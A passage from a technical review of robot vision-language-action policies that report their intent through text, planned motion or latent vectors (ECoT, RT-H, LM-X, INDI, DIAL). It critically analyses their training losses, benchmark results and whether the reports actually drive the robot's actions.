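| Text, then action | 50 | 0.509 | 0.011 | 0.0024 |
| Action, then text | 50 | 0.525 | 0.038 | 0.0024 |
| Action only | 50 | – | 0.015 | 0.0023 |
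| Text, then action | 25 | 0.534 | 0.097 | 0.0022 |
| Action only | 25 | – | −0.011 | 0.0023 |
| Text, then action | 10 | 0.547 | 0.145 | 0.0021 |
| Action only | 10 | – | 0.006 | 0.0024 |
| Text, then action, after RoboVQA | 50 | 0.531 | 0.160 | 0.0020 |
| Action only, after RoboVQA | 50 | – | 0.011 | 0.0023 |

Wulff and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that putting the action first makes the actions more accurate. The evidence for this is weak, because both cosines are close to what random directions would give and the squared errors are equal. The text scores don't show which order is better either. Action-first output scores higher on ROUGE-1, but text-first output scores higher on BLEU, at 0.151 against 0.133. Elsewhere the paper lists a ROUGE-1 score of 0.526 for what appears to be the same text-first run, since its other scores are identical. If that figure is correct, the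 difference in ROUGE-1 disappears.

Their other main conclusion is that writing text improves the actions. The joint model beats the action-only model with 10 or 25 bins, and with 50 bins after training on RoboVQA. With 50 bins and no such training, it does slightly worse. The pattern is regular enough that the effect may be real. But even the best cosine, 0.16, means the predicted movements bear little relation to the demonstrator's. A squared error of 0.0024 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.05 in each direction, and the model can only output values between −0.05 and 0.05. Wulff and colleagues report scores on held-out recordings, not how often the policy completes a task, so it is unclear whether any of these versions could push a block to the right place.

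Like any word-for-word comparison, the text scores penalise valid paraphrases, and they can even favour a wrong report. If the label is "pick up the bowl", the report "grasp the bowl" contains two of its four words, while "pick up the spoon" contains three despite naming the wrong object. Wulff and colleagues found possible paraphrases in their own results. In one, the model's output had "move" where the caption had "place", and gave the destination as the centre of the board instead of a green star. They couldn't tell from the words alone whether both meant the same spot.

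None of the scores compares the model's text with its action. Each output is scored separately against the recording, so a policy that writes "push left" and moves right gets no extra penalty for the mismatch. Wulff and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees that the description matches the trajectory, and they leave measuring this to future work. This is the most important measurement to add for a policy trained to be transparent.

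### Correcting a robot by editing its words

If a policy uses its text to choose an action, a person can correct the action by changing the text. With RT-H, an operator can see the current phrase on a screen, press a key and type a replacement such as "move arm left". The replacement is used in the action query instead of the policy's own phrase. At regular intervals, the system prompts the operator to continue with the correction, enter a new one or hand control back to the policy.

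With such help, RT-H reached very high success rates even on the tasks that needed the most precision. It also followed phrases that made no sense for the task. During "close pistachio jar", for example, it moved its arm away from the jar when told to. Only the phrase had changed, so this is good evidence that RT-H's actions depend on its phrases.

Belkhale and colleagues also used the corrections as training data. They collected 30 corrected episodes for each task and retrained only the query that produces the phrases, because the policy could already carry out the corrected ones. RT-H improved substantially. For comparison, they trained RT-2 on the same number of episodes in which people took over by remote control, and its success rate fell from 25% to 13%. The researchers suspect this happened because people move the robot differently than the policy does, whereas a typed phrase leaves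 the movement to the policy.

ECoT's text is too long to edit while the robot is moving, so Zawalski and colleagues let a person interrupt once per episode with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the policy's reasoning to account for the remark, and the policy kept the new text for five steps. On three of the hardest kinds of task, this raised the success rate from 32% to 80%. OpenVLA and RT-2-X gained less when ChatGPT added such remarks to their instructions.

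However, a remark may contain more than a correction to the policy's reasoning. "Release the mushroom now!" tells the robot when to open its gripper, and someone who says where the screwdriver is has already done the searching for the robot. The result shows that the policy can use better text, but not that faulty text caused the original failures.

### The delay, and writing only at key moments

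Text takes time to generate. ECoT raises the number of tokens per step from 7 to about 350. In *Fast ECoT*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured about five seconds per step on a single high-end graphics card, which is too slow for a robot to catch a slipping bottle. They cut this to 0.7 seconds by reusing old text and updating it in the background.

Several simpler remedies also depend on reusing text. Zawalski and colleagues kept the plan and subtask fixed for five steps, which made the policy 24% faster. Running a second copy of the policy to update the text in parallel made it 40% faster but doubled the computation. In 25 trials, the success rate was 63% for the original method and 72% and 65% for the faster ones. RT-H's two queries would double its response time, so Belkhale and colleagues trained the first to predict the phrase for the following step so that both could run at once.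 π0.5 updates its subtask less often than its movements.

With all of these methods, the report is older than the movement it accompanies. The delay matters little for "pick up the bowl", which stays accurate for several seconds. But if the robot drops the bowl on the way to the drawer, the text may still describe the bowl as held until the next update.

*OneTwoVLA* (Lin, Nai and colleagues, 2026) lets the policy decide when to update its text. The model, which is based on π0, begins each step with one of two special tokens that commits it to either writing or acting. When it writes, it describes the scene, lists a plan, summarises what it has done and says what to do next, such as "add orange juice". When it acts, it uses the most recent text. It is trained to write new text when the robot finishes a subtask, makes an error or needs to respond to a person. Gemini found the subtask boundaries,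 and on one task human checkers judged 81.5% of its choices correct.

The researchers tested OneTwoVLA on three long tasks: scrambling eggs with tomato, preparing hotpot and mixing cocktails. It succeeded in 87% of trials, compared with 57% for π0 trained on the same demonstrations. A two-model system, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro continually wrote commands for a version of π0, reached 63%. Each system had 20 trials per task.

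π0 sometimes lost its place and picked up beef again and again, whereas OneTwoVLA's text includes a record of the finished steps. The text may not deserve all the credit, because Lin and colleagues also gave the model the camera images from the last time it wrote. These serve as another kind of memory.

In the two-model system, a correct report can come too late. When the oil bottle slipped from the gripper, Gemini reported the slip only after the robot had reached the pouring position, and by then recovery was difficult. OneTwoVLA recovered from 8 of its 10 errors, compared with 7 of 12 for the two-model system, though these numbers are too small to show much. OneTwoVLA took about as long as π0 to complete the egg task, although it pauses for two to three seconds whenever it writes.

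The policy's choice of when to write comes from rules that Lin and colleagues acknowledge selecting by hand. An operator can therefore expect a new report in the kinds of situation those rules cover. After an unfamiliar error, the policy may not detect that anything has changed. It would then keep acting on its old text, and the operator would be reading an outdated report when a new one was most needed.

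### Learning from text without writing it

Developers can remove the delay entirely by training a policy on text and then skipping the text at run time. Mazzaglia, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, train one model to work in three modes, and a word in the prompt selects the mode:

- In "act" mode, it outputs an action directly, p(a | o, g).
- In "think" mode, it writes text first, p(z | o, g) · p(a | o, g, z).
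- In "follow" mode, it carries out text that someone else supplies, p(a | o, z).

Half of the training examples use think mode, and the other two modes share the rest equally.

On nine simulated tasks, the model in act mode did better than an ordinary VLA and generally better than an ECoT-style policy, whether the training set had 300 demonstrations or 3,000. It produced about three actions per second, while the ECoT-style policy took three times as long per action. On a real arm, it succeeded in 63% of trials, against 41% for OpenVLA. In a closer test on three of the harder simulated tasks, it performed about equally well in act and think modes. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning to write the text, as it did in Ganai and colleagues' trials on a real arm, where the policy also ran without text.

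Lin and colleagues are more sceptical about leaving out the text. They criticise ECoT-Lite, an earlier method that also skips reasoning at run time, for lowering performance and preventing the robot from interacting with people. Mazzaglia and colleagues cite the same work to support their own view. Both groups could be right if training on text provides part of the gain and writing it at run time provides the rest on longer tasks. Thinking improved Gemini Robotics 1.5 on tasks with many steps, whereas Mazzaglia and colleagues tested mostly short ones, such as placing and stacking objects. They expect that tasks requiring memory or complex reasoning would still benefit from text at run time.

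A policy in act mode produces no text, so an operator can't read its plan or notice that it has mislabelled a screwdriver. The operator can still give instructions in follow mode, and Mazzaglia and colleagues found that correct instructions from a simulator raised the success rate. But the operator has to tell from the robot's movement alone that it needs help.

Switching to think mode restores the text, but it also changes how the model produces its actions, because they can now depend on that text. Similar success rates don't show that the two modes would make the same choice in a particular scene. If asked to fetch a cup from a table with two cups, the model might take the left one in act mode and the right one in think mode, and succeed both times. Text from think mode is therefore a prediction of what the robot would do in act mode, and its accuracy would need testing.

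Later work continues in both directions. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) has a robot policy reason in words and images, and lets it skip parts of this reasoning to save time. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) replaces written reasoning with internal vectors. This policy performed well on two kinds of real robot, but people can no longer read its reasoning.

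## Policies that show their intent as planned motion and progress

A policy can also report its intent without words, by outputting the movement it plans to make up to the next milestone, or a number for how much of the task is done. It can do this at every control step, which is too often to generate a long text like ECoT's. But a planned movement is harder for a person to read than a sentence.

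LM-X, a policy from Lou and colleagues, is the most complete example. With each action chunk, it outputs a progress estimate called return-to-go, a planned motion called event-to-go, and a variance that estimates how unreliable the chunk is. Lou and colleagues claim that these outputs make explanation part of controlling the robot. Their experiments support the claim for some tasks but not others.

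### How LM-X computes its three signals

LM-X has about 6 billion parameters. A vision-language network turns the camera images and the instruction into features z. A small progress module reads only z and estimates the return-to-go R. It does not receive the robot's joint positions because it is meant to base its estimate on the scene instead of memorising the postures of a particular robot. The event module reads z, R and the joint positions, and generates the planned motion E. The action module reads z, R, the joint positions and the event module's hidden state, and generates the action chunk with its variance.

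Return-to-go is the sum of the rewards from the current step t to the last step T:

R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T.

Each step before the last has a reward of −1. The last step has a reward of 0 if the episode succeeds and −C if it fails, where C is a large constant. The training data have 30 steps per second, so the earlier 12-second bowl recording ends at step 360. At second 2, or step 60, the return-to-go label is −300 because 300 steps remain. If the robot had dropped the bowl at the end and C were 500, that label would be −800.

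The penalty therefore also affects the labels for moments before anything went wrong. Two recordings may look the same at second 2 but have the labels −300 and −800. The progress module can't distinguish them, so it predicts a value in between, which mixes the time remaining with the chance of failure. An operator who reads −400 can't tell whether the task is slow or at risk of failing.

Event-to-go is a sequence of actions that ends at the next event, such as the gripper closing on an object. If k is the step of that event, the training target is

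E_t = (a_t, a_{t+1}, …, a_k, a_k, …, a_k).

The last action is repeated until the sequence has 60 entries, which cover two seconds. For example, if the sequence had only six entries and each action set the gripper's height in centimetres, a descent to the bowl might be (6, 4, 2, 0, 0, 0). In the bowl recording, the gripper closes at second 3.5, which is step 105, so the target at second 2 contains 46 recorded actions and 14 copies of the last one.

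The 60 entries reach the next event in more than 86% of training samples. In the rest, the planned motion ends before the event. For example, if the plan covered only the first two seconds of a six-second carry, an operator would see which way the arm is heading but not where it will put the bowl down.

Much of the event target also duplicates the 30-entry action chunk, which starts at the same step. At second 2, the first 30 entries of the event target are exactly the commands that the action module learns to output. The planned motion adds about half a second of movement and its endpoint.

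The variance comes from the action module, which is a flow-matching decoder. For each number in its predicted direction v, the module also predicts a variance σ². If u is the correct direction, the loss for each number is

½ (v − u)² / σ² + ½ log σ².

If the squared error is 0.04, the loss is −0.30 when the module predicts a variance of 0.01, −1.11 when it predicts 0.04, and 0.02 when it predicts 1. The loss is lowest when the predicted variance matches the typical squared error, so the module can't minimize it by always predicting a small variance or always predicting a large one. LM-X then carries the variance through the flow-matching steps to the finished action and averages it over the joints, either across both arms or for each arm separately.

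Variance can be high even when there is no danger. If demonstrators passed an obstacle on both sides, the direction is hard to predict, though either path would work. Lou and colleagues say that the variance doesn't isolate what the model doesn't know or certify that the model is safe in unfamiliar situations.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the three losses:

L = 0.1 · L_progress + L_event + L_action.

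L_progress grows with the gap between the predicted and the labelled return-to-go, L_event is the squared error in the event module's predicted direction, and L_action is the variance loss above.

### Who marks the events, and what the failures teach

A program proposes the events from sensor signals, and annotators check each one and correct its timing. For pick-and-place tasks, the program marks when the gripper opens or closes, and annotators remove the incidental events. For cloth folding, it marks when the joints are nearly still. For wiping, an electrical circuit detects when the tool touches the surface, and changes of direction separate the strokes.

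Insertion needs a different method because the gripper doesn't open or close at the critical moment, just before the part enters the slot. Instead, the person steering the robot in virtual reality presses a button when the part is aligned. Annotators check this mark later, but unlike most intent labels, it comes from the demonstrator while she is performing the task.

Even when an event is marked accurately, the motion before it may not be intentional. In the bowl recording, the event target at second 2 copies the recorded motion up to the grasp, so it includes the accidental bump as if it were planned.

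The training data contain more than 20,000 hours of real robot recordings, a third of them from one humanoid, the AgiBot G1. Over 1,000 hours show trained policies failing, with missed grasps, stalls and switches from one object to another. Training took about 20 days on 64 GPUs.

LM-X uses the failures only to train its progress module. Every hundredth training step draws on failed episodes, and the event and action modules are frozen during those steps. The policy therefore doesn't learn to copy failed movements, and nobody has to decide what a failing robot was trying to do. But event-to-go, the only one of the three signals that describes a goal, is not trained on the failed recordings. If the robot misses the bowl, its progress estimate is based on some relevant training, while its planned motion depends on whatever recoveries the successful recordings contain.

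### The five-task study

Before the full training run, Lou and colleagues tested the design in RoboTwin2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots. They pretrained several versions on 45 of the tasks, then trained them further on the other five and tested each version in 50 trials per task. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Actions only | Actions and event-to-go | All three signals, added late | All three signals from the start |
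|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over microphone | 76 | 92 | 82 | 88 |
| Lift pot | 84 | 86 | 86 | 92 |
| Open microwave | 54 | 16 | 62 | 62 |
| Rank coloured blocks | 48 | 66 | 74 | 90 |
| Hit block with hammer | 56 | 60 | 60 | 66 |
| Average | 63.6 | 64.0 | 72.8 | 79.6 |

The paper calls the fourth column "post-hoc" because the network gets its heads for the three signals only in the second stage of training. The signals are still built-in reports, not after-the-fact explanations.

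The table reports only completed tasks, so it doesn't show which policy explains itself better. The policy in the last column completed more tasks, but its planned motions could in principle describe its behaviour less accurately than those of the policy with late heads.

The study is small but gives useful evidence about performance. The jointly trained version succeeded in 199 of 250 trials and the late-trained version in 182. Each version was trained only once, so chance may explain some of the difference. The jointly trained version also learned from 20 failed episodes per task during pretraining. The late-trained version apparently saw none of these failures, because it was pretrained on actions alone and then trained further only on successes. Some of the gap could therefore come from the missing failure data rather than from when the heads were trained.

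Adding the heads late improved on the action-only policy by 9.2 points, compared with 16 for joint training. A developer who already has a trained policy could therefore probably get much of the benefit without retraining from scratch.

### Results on robots

Lou and colleagues then compared the fully trained LM-X with π0.5 and with GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots. The comparison covered seven tasks on four kinds of robot, with 500 to 1,200 demonstrations and 20 trials per task. For each task, they used validation data to decide whether LM-X's action module should receive the event module's hidden state. The second column shows their choice, and the others show success rates in percent.

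| Task | Event input to the action module | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 | LM-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision part insertion | On | 20 | 0 | 80 or 60 |
| Sorting tableware | On | 20 | 15 | 90 |
| Placing a bottle, two arms | On | 75 | 40 | 90 |
| Placing a bottle, one arm | Off | 70 | 75 | 70 |
| Placing a tape roll | Off | 75 | 45 | 65 |
| Folding cloth | Off | 60 | 30 | 80 |
| Inserting batteries | Off | 35 | 50 | 40 |

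The paper reports averages of 73.5% for LM-X, 50.7% for GR00T and 36.4% for π0.5. However, it gives LM-X's result for part insertion as 80% in the results table and 60% in the text. The reported number of additional successes also fits 60%. Using that figure would lower LM-X's average to 70.7%, still well above the other two.

Across the 50 tasks of the simulated benchmark, LM-X succeeded in 74.1% of trials and GR00T in 55.4%. LM-X did much better at stamping a seal (74% against 22%) and worse at hitting a block with a hammer (25% against 40%). The models differ in training data and size as well as in their reports, so these comparisons show that LM-X is a capable policy but not that its signals are the reason. The five-task study is better evidence of whether the signals improve performance.

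### How accurate the signals are

Lou and colleagues tested the signals themselves by comparing the pretrained LM-X with the same network trained only on each task's demonstrations. All three signals improved with pretraining.

| Test, averaged over seven tasks | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Progress: rank correlation with the label | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Progress: squared error | 0.100 | 0.050 |
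| Planned motion: squared error | 0.884 | 0.520 |
| Variance: detection of large action errors | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Variance: warning time before a failure | 0.93 s | 1.54 s |

The progress correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks, because the labelled return-to-go rises by one at every step of an episode, even when the robot is making a mistake or the episode fails. A step counter would therefore score a perfect 1.0. The progress module has no step counter, so its score does show that it can order the moments of an episode from the images, but correctly reporting a setback would lower that score.

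The evidence that it detects setbacks comes from a few illustrated episodes. In one, the robot reached for a yellow object, then abandoned it and turned to a green one, and the estimate dropped immediately. In another, the estimate dropped when the robot picked up a pear by its thin stem, though the robot went on to complete the task. It's unclear whether that grasp was unstable or only looked that way.

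Return-to-go also rose when a gripper came into the camera's view and fell when both grippers left it. These changes may reflect progress on the task, but the module may have only learned to associate visible grippers with progress, which the paper lists as a possible shortcut.

The error of the planned motion ranged from 0.170 for part insertion to 1.634 for the tape roll. Like Wulff and colleagues' text scores, it measures how well the report matches a demonstration rather than what the policy does next.

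To test the variance, the researchers labelled roughly the worst tenth of action chunks as large errors and checked whether the variance ranked them above the others. It scored 0.59, a clear success given that a random ranking would score about 0.10, although many chunks would still be out of order. In one illustrated episode, a gripper putting bread in a basket swayed back and forth before the grasp. The variance rose during the swaying and fell once the gripper closed. Here it distinguished hesitation from a normal approach, which a bystander can't always do by watching the arm.

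The failure alarm goes off when variance suddenly increases three times in a row. The researchers set the threshold so that 10% of successful episodes would cause a false alarm, and measured the time from the alarm to the failure in ten failed episodes per task. It averaged 1.54 seconds, which gives a person little time to react but is probably long enough for a program to stop the arm. The average doesn't show how many failures caused no alarm, and the researchers haven't yet used the alarms to stop or correct a robot.

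### Whether the planned motion controls the robot

LM-X's action module computes the variance along with the movement, but the policy doesn't use it to choose a different movement in any of these experiments. Return-to-go enters the action module on every task. The planned motion, which is the signal closest to a statement of intent, enters it on only some tasks.

For their five simulated tasks, Lou and colleagues trained LM-X further both with and without the event input to the action module. The results, again in percent, were:

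| Task | Event input on | Event input off |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over microphone | 88 | 88 |
| Lift pot | 80 | 92 |
| Open microwave | 2 | 62 |
| Rank coloured blocks | 90 | 78 |
| Hit block with hammer | 66 | 60 |
| Average | 65.2 | 76.0 |

LM-X's reported average of 79.6% comes from leaving the planned-motion input on for the blocks and hammer tasks and off for the other three. If the planned motion had influenced the action on every task, as the claim about control suggests, LM-X would have averaged 65.2%, barely more than the policy trained on actions alone. The microwave task accounts for nearly all of this drop. Excluding that task, LM-X averages 81.0% with the input on and 79.5% with it off.

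Training with event-to-go alone cut success on the microwave task from 54% to 16%. The researchers suggest that a coarse plan isn't enough for a task with so much contact. A robot pulling a door open has to keep adjusting its grip and direction, and a rough guide to the next event may interfere. To reduce this problem, they hid the event module's hidden state from the action module 20% of the time during pretraining, but this evidently didn't prevent it on every task.

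When the event input is off, LM-X still computes a planned motion and can show it on a screen, but the action module doesn't receive it. The planned motion and the action then come from separate heads, although both still depend on the progress estimate and shared features. An operator would see the same kind of signal whether the event input is on or off, so she couldn't tell from it whether the arm is using the planned motion.

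This limits how she can diagnose a mistake. When the robot picks up a spoon instead of the bowl, it may have chosen the wrong goal if its planned motion led to the spoon, or chosen correctly and moved badly if the plan led to the bowl. Lou and colleagues propose this use but say that such readings are only hypotheses. They are even less trustworthy with the event input off, because the robot could show a correct plan without using it to act.

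The strongest evidence for the claim comes from the tests on real robots. On the three tasks with the event input on, LM-X beat GR00T by an average of 42 points, or 48 using the higher figure for part insertion. On the four tasks with it off, the average lead was 4 points. The planned motion may therefore be valuable for tasks with several clear stages, such as sorting tableware. But the developers left the input on for tasks where it had done well in validation, and the paper gives no real-robot results for the same tasks with the input off. GR00T may also have done especially badly on these tasks for other reasons.

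Even when the hidden-state input is on, good performance doesn't show that the arm follows the displayed plan, because the hidden state may contain more than the motion on the screen. A match between plan and movement wouldn't show this either, because the two modules train on largely the same recorded commands and would tend to agree even if they weren't connected. Showing it would require an intervention test, in which someone gives the action module a plan for reaching the spoon, keeps the images fixed and checks whether the arm changes course. Lou and colleagues leave such counterfactual tests to future work.

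### Goal images and coarse reference motions

Other policies output a picture of the goal. *CoT-VLA* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy with 7 billion parameters that generates an image of the scene a set number of frames ahead, then generates the actions. The image step can learn from videos without robot commands because a later frame serves as the label, so the goals need neither annotators nor marked events. Zhao and colleagues report that the policy outperformed the best earlier model by 17% on real robots and 6% in simulation.

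A goal image is probably the easiest of these reports for a person to understand. A picture of the bowl in the gripper shows both the object and the intended result. It doesn't show the path, so a bystander can't tell whether the arm is about to pass through the space where her hand is. The image also shows the scene a set number of frames ahead, which may be in the middle of a movement. A picture of the gripper hovering between the bowl and the spoon wouldn't show which one the robot is going to pick up.

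LM-X's planned motion can show the robot's path and where it ends. But a two-armed robot may need 14 numbers for every step, and few people could read a list of joint positions, so a program would have to convert them into a line on the camera image. Even then, the line wouldn't show whether the robot was going to grasp the bowl or push it away. Lou and colleagues set five questions for their experiments, none of them about whether people can understand the signals.

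*ACoT-VLA* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reports intent as motion, but connects the report to the action more directly than LM-X does. Its policy, which builds on π0.5, first generates a coarse reference motion of 15 actions, taking every second frame, and then a finer chunk of 10 consecutive actions. The action head receives an encoding of the reference motion, whereas LM-X's action module receives only a hidden state. A person who displays the reference motion on a screen therefore sees something the action head receives, and could change it to see how the arm responds.

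The training method also encourages the action head to use the reference. During training, *ACoT-VLA* gives the head the recorded motion instead of the policy's own predictions, which are unstable at first. The recorded motion contains about half of the ten commands the head must output, so the head can easily reduce the loss by copying them. At deployment, the head receives the policy's predicted motion, which may be wrong.

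The head also receives guidance from a second module, which extracts a vector of movement cues that people cannot read from the network's internal features. In LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 96.9% of trials. Adding only the readable reference motion raised this to 98.3%, only the vector to 98.1%, and both to 98.5%. On real robots, the full system reached 66.7%, compared with 61.0% for π0.5. In LIBERO, the vector helped almost as much as the motion a person could have checked, though the benchmark leaves little room for improvement.

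## Intent that the policy uses but does not report

Some policies compute their movements from a latent intent, an internal vector that represents the goal, but output only motor commands and do not report the goal. In ACoT-VLA, a vector that people cannot read helped the policy about as much as a reference motion that a person could check.

Developers like latent intents partly because they add little computing time. INDI, a method that adds one to an existing policy, raised the time per query from 56.1 to 61.5 milliseconds for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. That delay is tiny compared with the time ECoT takes to write its text. But because the policy doesn't report its latent intent, an operator learns no more from it than from an ordinary policy.

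### How INDI trains a latent intent

Lee and colleagues propose a method called INDI (Intention Distillation). Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce what another, the teacher, computes. In INDI, the teacher is Cosmos-Reason2-8B, an NVIDIA vision-language model for physical scenes, and its parameters stay fixed.

For each training segment, the teacher receives the current image, the instruction, a rough summary of the commands and a video of the next 1.6 seconds. The teacher is prompted to reason briefly about what changes, then write one sentence about the outcome the segment achieves or approaches. For the bowl recording at second 2, the sentence might be "The gripper closes on the rim of the bowl so that the bowl can be lifted toward the drawer".

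The main training target comes from the teacher's hidden states at its middle layer while it processes the evidence, before it writes anything. Lee and colleagues average these states into eight vectors of 4,096 numbers each. The sentence supplies a second target, and the final frame of the segment supplies a third.

The policy has no video of the future, so it has to infer the teacher's vectors from its ordinary inputs. Eight additional vectors in its action decoder, called intent queries, read the image, the instruction and the joint positions. Halfway through the decoder, a small network P projects their states h₁ to h₈ into the teacher's format. The intent loss compares them with the targets t₁ to t₈:

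L_intent = average over k of [1 − cos(P(h_k), t_k)].

It is 0 when every pair points the same way and 1 when every pair is at right angles.

With this loss alone, the decoder could learn to reproduce the teacher's vectors and then ignore them when it computes the movement. Lee and colleagues use two mechanisms to prevent that. In a random half of the training updates, they stop the rest of the decoder from reading the image and instruction directly, so this information can reach the movement only through the intent queries. In the same updates, they also replace each example's intent with the intent from another example and compare the prediction losses:

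L_mismatch = max(0, 0.05 + D_right − D_swap).

D_right is the loss with the correct intent and D_swap is the loss with the wrong one. If D_right is 0.30 and D_swap is 0.32, L_mismatch is 0.03, and it would be zero if D_swap were at least 0.35. This is similar to an intervention test during training, but it only requires the wrong intent to make predictions worse, not the decoder to produce the movement that the wrong intent calls for.

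The full loss is

L = L_action + 0.5 · (L_intent + L_image + L_text) + 0.1 · L_mismatch,

where L_image and L_text compare two further sets of vectors with the final frame and the sentence. At deployment, the developers remove the teacher and let the whole decoder read the image and instruction again. The movement can then depend on them without going through the intent.

### How much INDI improves a policy

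Lee and colleagues added INDI to GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 and compared each policy with a version without INDI, trained on the same demonstrations. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Test | Policy | Without INDI | With INDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv-Bridge, 4 simulated tasks | GR00T N1.7 | 64.3 | 84.7 |
| SimplerEnv-Bridge, 4 simulated tasks | π0.5 | 52.3 | 58.8 |
| RoboCasa Kitchen, 24 simulated tasks | GR00T N1.7 | 64.1 | 70.3 |
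| RoboCasa Kitchen, 24 simulated tasks | π0.5 | 34.9 | 41.4 |
| 4 tasks on real arms | GR00T N1.7 | 62.0 | 68.7 |

The 20.4-point gain in the first row comes mostly from one task, putting an eggplant in a basket, where success rose from 36% to 96%. The other three tasks improved by 7.1 points on average, which is close to the gains in the other rows.

On the real arms, the policy with INDI succeeded in 412 of 600 trials and the ordinary policy in 372. The gains were largest on the two longer tasks, stacking cubes and storing an object in a drawer. Lee and colleagues suggest that intent helps when a robot has to keep several stages in order. The stacking results fit this, since the policies differed little until the robot had to fetch the second cube. But in the drawer task, the gap was already 20 points at the first grasp and narrowed to 12 points by the end.

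To check whether the teacher's vectors cause the improvement, Lee and colleagues trained several other versions and tested them all in one fixed SimplerEnv-Bridge run. The last column leaves out the eggplant task.

| What the added vectors learn | All four tasks | Without eggplant |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added, actions only | 61.5 | 72.0 |
| Final frame and sentence, no intent queries | 60.0 | 69.3 |
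| Intent queries with no target of their own | 57.0 | 67.3 |
| Intent queries trained on the final frame | 68.0 | 70.0 |
| Intent queries trained on the teacher's vectors only | 76.0 | 80.0 |
| Full INDI | 85.5 | 80.7 |

The added vectors do more than give the network extra capacity. The teacher's vectors improve success whether or not the eggplant task is included, but the final-frame and sentence targets add almost nothing beyond them on the other three tasks.

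Success also depends on the choice of teacher. With Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher, it fell to 54.5%, below the action-only policy. This teacher's vectors hardly vary between segments. Their average cosine distance from the mean direction is 0.0027, compared with 0.0327 for Cosmos-Reason2. A student could therefore nearly minimize the intent loss by always producing the same vector, which would give the decoder no information about the current objective.

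### What the latent contains

Lee and colleagues could use a recording's latent intent to predict which of the four tasks it showed, with 86.2% accuracy on new episodes. Accuracy was 55.7% when the intent queries had no target. However, each task has its own instruction, which the intent queries can read, so a latent that only encoded the instruction would also predict the task well.

The stages of a task provide better evidence for a local objective, because the instruction stays the same throughout. A classifier using the latent distinguished early, middle and late moments with 77.8% accuracy, against 33.3% by chance. The latents were also more alike for the same task done with different movements than for different tasks done with similar movements, so the latent is more than a summary of the coming motor commands.

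### Editing the intent while the robot works

A classifier can find information that the policy never uses. Lee and colleagues therefore changed the latent during simulated episodes and recorded what the robot did.

In the first test, replacing the latent intent with zeros reduced success from 85.5% to 45.5%, so the decoder uses the latent. But the policy was never trained on an all-zero intent, so the zeros might disrupt it regardless of what the latent normally represents.

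A second experiment changed only the part of the latent that differs between tasks. Let h be the current internal state, μ the average state for another task, and U a matrix whose columns are the directions in which the four task averages differ. The edited state is

h′ = h + U(Uᵀμ − Uᵀh).

For example, if h is (2, 5), μ is (7, 1), and the tasks differ only in the first number, h′ is (7, 5). Lee and colleagues repeated the edit after each of nine decoder blocks, because later blocks could otherwise restore the original objective. They also edited the vectors that predict the final frame and the sentence, so the results don't isolate the effect of the intent queries. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the robot completed its original task, with 50 episodes per cell.

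| Robot's task | Spoon injected | Carrot injected | Stacking injected | Eggplant injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put spoon on towel | 88 | 62 | 58 | 24 |
| Put carrot on plate | 50 | 84 | 56 | 32 |
| Stack blocks | 48 | 42 | 72 | 36 |
| Put eggplant in basket | 42 | 48 | 44 | 94 |

Injecting the robot's own task left success at 84.5% on average. Injecting a different task reduced it to 45.2%, and random noise reduced it to 1.0%. Lee and colleagues describe the edits for the robot's own task and for other tasks as equally strong, so they conclude that the content of the latent affects behaviour.

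The edits differ in size, though, because the formula moves h from its current coordinates to the injected average, and that distance will usually be longer when the average belongs to another task. Some of the drop could therefore come from the size of the change, regardless of its direction. A random change of the same length would be a fairer control than noise of unstated size.

The numbers also show only that the robot failed at its own task more often. Lee and colleagues don't report how often it attempted the injected task, and because the two tasks use different objects, the robot may often have been unable to complete the injected one. Even with the wrong objective, the robot still completed its original task in nearly half of the episodes, presumably because the decoder can read the image and the instruction directly.

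The third experiment used the same kind of edit to make the latent resemble an early or a late stage of the task. Success fell to 7.3% with the early stage and 5.5% with the late one. In the illustrated episodes, the robot hovered over the carrot without grasping it when the early stage was injected. When the late stage was injected, it moved to the towel and pressed down with an empty gripper, as if putting down the spoon. Because these specific mistakes fit the injected stages, they are stronger evidence than the success rates. But Lee and colleagues don't count how often such mistakes happened, and even injecting the correct stage left success at only 50%, 70% and 32% on the three tasks they illustrate.

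The empty gripper also illustrates that the method cannot mark an intent as wrong, a limit Lee and colleagues acknowledge. They describe the intent as "recovered rather than chosen". The policy computes one intent per query and uses it immediately. It can't weigh two possible objectives, hold one for the rest of the task, or accept a person's correction to its objective. The intents also come only from successful demonstrations.

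### DIAL: a predicted future as the only route for the instruction

INDI forces information through the latent during half of training but leaves other routes open at deployment. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, close one of them permanently. Their policy has two modules. A vision-language model with about 3 billion parameters reads the image o and the instruction ℓ and produces a latent x. A smaller action module receives x, the image and the joint positions q, but not the instruction:

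x = f(o, ℓ), and then a is drawn from π(a | x, o, q).

π0.5 has a similar structure, with a sentence in place of x.

In DIAL, x predicts what the camera will see at the end of the action chunk, usually 16 steps later. It does so without generating a picture. The model's vision encoder turns an image into 64 vectors that preserve its spatial layout, and x predicts those vectors for the future frame. The loss is

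L_future = ‖x − Enc(o_{t+H})‖²,

where Enc is the vision encoder and H is the length of the chunk. The action module then works out which commands would lead from the current view to the predicted one.

The two modules first train separately, and the action module receives the encoding of the true future frame. In the second stage it receives x instead, and the whole network trains to minimise L_future + L_action. The action loss can now change x too, which makes x more useful for movement. But x may then also carry information for the action module that isn't part of the image prediction, as long as this doesn't raise L_future too much.

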